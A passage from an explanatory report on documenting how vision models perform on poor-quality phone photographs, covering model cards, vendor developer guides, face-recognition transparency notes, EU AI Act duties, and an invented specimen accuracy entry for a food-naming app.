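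A developer who controls only the app should start by preserving detail that the phone has already recorded. Turning the picture upright and sending a full-size crop are less risky than restoration, which can invent detail. The app can also take several shots and use the model's most common answer, even if the provider does not report the model's confidence. Five shots require five requests, so this makes more sense for reading a medicine label than for naming a garden plant. Switching to a different model may help more than any of these, since GPT-4.1 identified about twice as many products as Molmo in the faulty photographs that Garg and colleagues tested.

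Training is the main option for someone who controls the model but not the photographs. A reasonable first approach to try is taking a model trained on varied data, fine-tuning it on both clean and degraded pictures, and then averaging its weights with those from before fine-tuning.

A developer who controls both the app and the model can find out which faults are common in the uploads and train the model on those. The app can send only very dark pictures for enhancement and use the low-resolution corrections only for tiny ones. The developer should test all the measures together, because their separate gains may not add up. In Baek and colleagues' tests with images on a screen, a ResNet-50 trained with augmentation and extra data beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 21 points with automatic exposure, but by only 4.5 points when Lens chose the camera settings. With printed images, its lead was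 19 points with automatic exposure and 22 with Lens.

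## Documenting the conditions in which a model does poorly

None of these measures fully restores accuracy, so whoever releases a model or an app still has to tell people where it fails. This information usually goes in a model card. Companies that sell access to a model online often put it in a developer guide. For some products in the European Union, the law will soon require it in the instructions for use.

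### The model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages. Makers of electronic components already published how each part performs under different test conditions, but nothing similar existed for trained models.

The "Factors" section of the model card matters most for photographs. It covers the groups of people in the data, the instruments that captured the input, and the environment. For a face detector, Mitchell and colleagues list instrument factors such as the lens, image stabilisation, high dynamic range, the background blur of portrait mode, aperture, shutter speed and ISO. Their examples of environment are low light and humid air.

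In this part of the card, the developer states which factors could foreseeably change the model's performance and which of those they tested. If they left any untested, they should explain why. They then report disaggregated results, meaning separate results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

Mitchell and colleagues' example card for a smile detector lists camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but it reports results only by age and gender, because no public set of smiling faces recorded the other factors. The test pictures show celebrities, who probably appear in better light than most people do. One of the intended uses was describing pictures to blind people, whose photographs are often dark or blurred. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the gap and recommend a test set that records the camera and the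 lighting.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also says that model cards probably can't be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. A card is only as reliable as the people who write it, so the paper recommends outside audits as well.

### Google's cards for object and face detection

Google's model card *Object Detection* describes a model that detects more than 550 kinds of object. Google warns that the model may perform worse at night, in back-lit or side-lit scenes, with blur or noise, at oblique angles and through a fisheye lens. Google recommends images of at least 300,000 pixels, requires an object to cover at least 1 percent of the image, and cautions that the model may miss an object if less than a quarter of it is visible.

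An app can count a picture's pixels before sending it, but it cannot check the 1 percent rule until something has found the object. One percent also covers more pixels in a larger picture. It is a square 55 pixels across in a picture of 300,000 pixels and 349 pixels across in a 12-megapixel phone photograph. A relative limit makes sense if the detector first shrinks every picture to a similar size, as most do.

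The card gives results by kind of object. The measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. The mean was 0.43 on a public set of about 40,000 images and 0.34 on about 5,000 pictures of consumer products. On the public set, scores were above 0.7 for cars and animals and below 0.3 for toys, food and some appliances. The card has no results by light or blur, so the developer of a grocery app can learn that food is difficult in general, but not how much more difficult it is in a dim kitchen.

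Google's *Face Detection* gives limits for distance (the model may miss a face whose pupils are less than 10 pixels apart) and for the angle of the head. It also reports recall, the share of faces the model finds, by the size of the face. Recall was 0.91 for faces that fill more than half of the image and 0.93 or 0.94 for the other five sizes. Google calls this variation significant, though the largest gap is three percentage points. Poor light and blur get only one sentence each, and the one on light says "Poorly illuminated faces might not be detected."

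The difference is probably due to what was easy to measure. Google calculated face size from boxes that annotators had already drawn, and paid people to judge apparent age, gender and skin tone. But software can calculate the average brightness and sharpness inside those boxes without new annotation. Brightness is an imperfect measure of light, because dark hair or skin lowers it even in a well-lit room. A developer would still have learned more from results by brightness than from the sentence.

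### Guidance for vision-language models

For the models behind current assistants, the closest equivalent is the guidance for developers. Anthropic's guide covers 19 models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and its examples use a version of the programming interface dated 21 October 2026. OpenAI's guide covers GPT-6 Astra. Google has two undated guides. The examples in Google Cloud's *Image understanding* use several models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other guide is for developers who use the Gemini interface directly, and its examples use Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Multimodal understanding*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers Nova 2 Lite, which was released by December 2025.

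| Guide | Poor light | Blur or low quality | Rotation | Small images or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Possible errors | Possible errors | Possible errors under 200 pixels |
| OpenAI | – | Image must be clear enough to analyse | Possible errors | Enlarge small text |
| Google Cloud | – | Possible errors | Possible errors | Possible errors at extremely low resolution |
| Google, Gemini interface | – | Use clear images | Check rotation | Higher resolution setting helps with fine text |
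| AWS | – | – | – | Crop to enlarge small text |

None of these guides mentions poor light or gives an accuracy figure for any of the other conditions. Getty's card for its image generator doesn't mention poor light either.

Anthropic gives the most specific limit, 200 pixels. A separate help page for users of its app says that images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels or more work best. Neither page describes performance between those sizes, where much of the loss may occur. In a test by Li, Wang and colleagues, four older models scored 5 to 15 points higher at 896 pixels than at 224.

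Anthropic's warning about low-quality, rotated and very small images has also barely changed since its 2024 guide to the Claude 3 models, although newer models accept far more detail. A developer cannot tell from the warning whether switching to a newer model would help with rotated photographs. Google Cloud's warning is nearly identical but omits the number. Since the two companies use nearly the same words for different models, the wording probably doesn't come from measurements of either company's models.

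When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* required images to be "clear enough for a human to understand". It now requires them to be "clear enough for the model to analyze". The old rule was easy to apply, but it was often wrong because models and people fail on different pictures. The new rule corrects this, but it is circular because a developer has to run the model to find out whether a picture meets it.

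Amazon describes photographic conditions more fully for its specialised products. AWS lists the direction and intensity of light, camera focus and video resolution among the factors affecting its check that a face belongs to a live person. AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, a card for a model that turns images and text into vectors, lists lighting, camera angle and partly hidden objects. The Nova 2 Lite guide mentions none of these conditions, although AWS's *Vision understanding prompting best practices*, for the first version of Nova, asked for images without excessive blur or pixelation.

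The contrast may reflect the breadth of the newer models. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes another reporting format, points out that the original guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models. The developer of an assistant has to document charts, screenshots and text as well as photographs, which leaves less room to discuss dim rooms than in the model card for a face detector, whose inputs are all photographs of faces.

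Shorter documents can still contain limits that software can check. Oracle's documentation for a text-recognition service gives a minimum image size of 32 by 32 pixels and a minimum letter height of 15 pixels. It doesn't give the accuracy at those sizes, but an app can check whether the letters are tall enough.

### Face recognition and unequal errors

Microsoft publishes transparency notes, which customers can use themselves or share with the people a system affects. In *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, part of the material for its face recognition service, Microsoft says that accuracy depends on the camera and how the customer configures it, the surroundings, and how people behave in front of the camera. Microsoft therefore considers it impossible to give one accuracy estimate that applies to every customer's system.

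Working with customers, Microsoft also found that poor photographs had caused some errors first attributed to unfairness. A photograph that is too dark or blurred may fail to match, whoever is in it. Microsoft acknowledges that such photographs can be more common for some demographic groups than others. It now offers a quality check that flags problems with lighting, blur, covered faces and head angle, and a sample app that suggests corrections as the user takes the picture.

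An invented example shows why a card should report results by group and by condition together. Suppose a face matcher fails on 2 percent of well-lit photographs and 20 percent of dark ones, whichever group the person belongs to. If 10 percent of group A's photographs are dark and 30 percent of group B's are, the failure rates are:

Group A: 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 3.8 percent

Group B: 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 20 = 7.4 percent

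Results by group alone would show that B has almost twice as many failures but not why, and results by light alone would not show that B is more affected. With both, the company can see that better lighting where members of group B take their photographs would close the gap. It can also see that B still has more failures even though the matcher fails equally often on equally dark photographs from each group.

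### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. The Act sets no minimum score, but the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

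Under Article 13, these instructions must give the accuracy that the provider tested and that a customer can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

A dim room is clearly a foreseeable circumstance for a system that analyses phone photographs, but it is less clear whether the provider has to publish a separate accuracy figure for dim rooms. The Act requires the provider to state an expected level of accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it, so a provider could argue that one overall figure and a sentence about light are enough. However, the Act also requires instructions to be complete, clear and relevant to the organisations using the system, and an overall figure of 95 percent is not much help to a clinic that photographs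 every patient in poor light.

The duties apply to providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people at a distance or sorting job applications, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Software like Google's eye-screening system would normally fall into this second category if a company sold it in Europe, but an app that names garden plants would not. The list of high-risk biometric uses excludes checking that a person is who they claim to be, as when a face unlocks a phone. An app that reads food labels to blind people would probably fall outside the rules too, although its errors can be dangerous to someone with an allergy.

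The Act originally set the starting dates as 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed in 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, though some open models are exempt. The rules do not mention photographic conditions, so providers have considerable freedom in how they describe them.

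### Warnings without numbers

The main objection to a warning such as "avoid blurry images" is that people often cannot judge which images to avoid. Few of the blind users in Garg and colleagues' survey were confident that they could, and sighted users may misjudge which faults affect the model's performance.

Most users never see the warning, because vendors write their guidance for developers. A developer can protect users only by building a check into the app, and the check needs a threshold, which "poor lighting" does not supply. If the check relies on the camera settings stored in the file, it also has to run before the app sends the photograph, because neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive those settings.

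Vendors say they cannot test every condition of use. AWS explains in its model card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), that no single dataset can capture performance and that two apps built for the same purpose may perform differently. It advises customers to test the model on their own material. Microsoft likewise tells customers of its face service to test it under real-life conditions and with real-life data.

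A vendor that wanted to test every combination of five levels of light, five of blur, four subject sizes, four orientations and ten phones would have 4,000 combinations to cover. At 400 photographs per combination, the test would need 1.6 million, and it would still leave out framing, glare and unfamiliar subjects.

But the vendor does not need to test every combination. Changing one condition at a time takes only 24 sets of photographs (one normal set and 23 variations), or 9,600 photographs. A few more sets could cover common pairs of faults, such as darkness with motion blur. A large company could manage this, given that four researchers marked 7,436 captions by hand for Garg and colleagues' study. Without the vendor's results, every customer has to repeat the same basic tests, and small developers will probably skip them.

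Although the reply is a good reason not to promise a particular accuracy in every customer's app, it doesn't justify publishing no figures by condition. A figure for dim photographs comes from one test, but developers can use it to compare models even if their own users get somewhat different results.

Readers may trust a precise figure more than it deserves. For example, a result from artificially darkened pictures without noise could make a model look much safer in a dark kitchen than it is. A useful entry therefore has to describe the test photographs as carefully as it reports the score.

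### A specimen entry

The following entry is invented. It is for an imaginary phone app that names packaged food, and it covers a single condition.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Dim indoor light: an exposure value from 3 to 5, calculated from the aperture, shutter speed and ISO in the file. No flash. The front of the packet fills at least half of the frame, upright and in focus. |
| How the images were obtained | Each of 400 volunteers photographed a different product at home with their own phone, once in dim light and once in good light (an exposure value from 9 to 11). No product or volunteer appeared in the training data. |
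| Number | 400 photographs in dim light and 400 in good light |
| Accuracy in dim light | 78.0% (95% interval 73.9 to 82.1) |
| Accuracy in good light | 94.0% (95% interval 91.7 to 96.3) |
| Accuracy drop | 16.0 points (95% interval 11.9 to 20.1) |
| Definition of a correct answer | Product type, brand and variety all correct |
| Typical error | Of 88 wrong answers in dim light, 57 named the right brand but the wrong variety, and 31 named another brand. Only 9 expressed any doubt. |
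| System behaviour | At exposure values from 3 to 5, the app offers to turn on the phone's light before it answers. Below 3, it asks for another photograph. Both functions were off during the test. |
| Advice | Turn on a lamp or the phone's light. Do not rely on the answer if an allergy is involved. |
| Not tested | Exposure values below 3, shiny packets, and dim light combined with blur or bad framing |
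| Version | App 3.2, with model version 14. The app reduces photographs to 2,000 pixels on the longer side. |
| Test date | 2 to 13 November 2026 |

The interval for the accuracy drop uses the fact that each product appears in both sets. In this example, 72 products went from right in good light to wrong in dim light, and 8 went the other way. For n pairs, with b changes in one direction and c in the other, the margin of error is approximately:

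Margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 72, c = 8 and n = 400, the margin is 4.1 points.

The version entry records the app as well as the model because either can change the result. If an app update reduced photographs to 1,000 pixels, small print might become unreadable and the old figures would no longer apply, even though the model was the same. *EvalCards* similarly says that documents describing a whole AI service must separate evidence about the model from the effects of the software around it. In the specimen, switching off the app's two lighting functions during the test serves this purpose.

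The statement "performance may degrade in poor lighting" is true of a model that loses 1 point in a dim room, of one that loses 60 and, because of the word "may", even of one that loses nothing. No test could show it to be wrong, whereas another team could test the specimen entry by photographing 400 products at the same exposure values and might get a different result.

A developer can also use the specimen, for example by putting its exposure value into the app's quality check. When the model makes an error, it usually still gets the brand right, so the app could ask the user to confirm the variety. If a fifth of users' photographs are dim and the rest are good, the developer can expect an overall accuracy of about 91 percent.

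Most users don't need the whole table. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed format, presents the same results differently to different kinds of reader. For the person holding the packet, the app could reduce the table to two sentences: "In dim light, about one answer in five is wrong. Turn on a light and try again."
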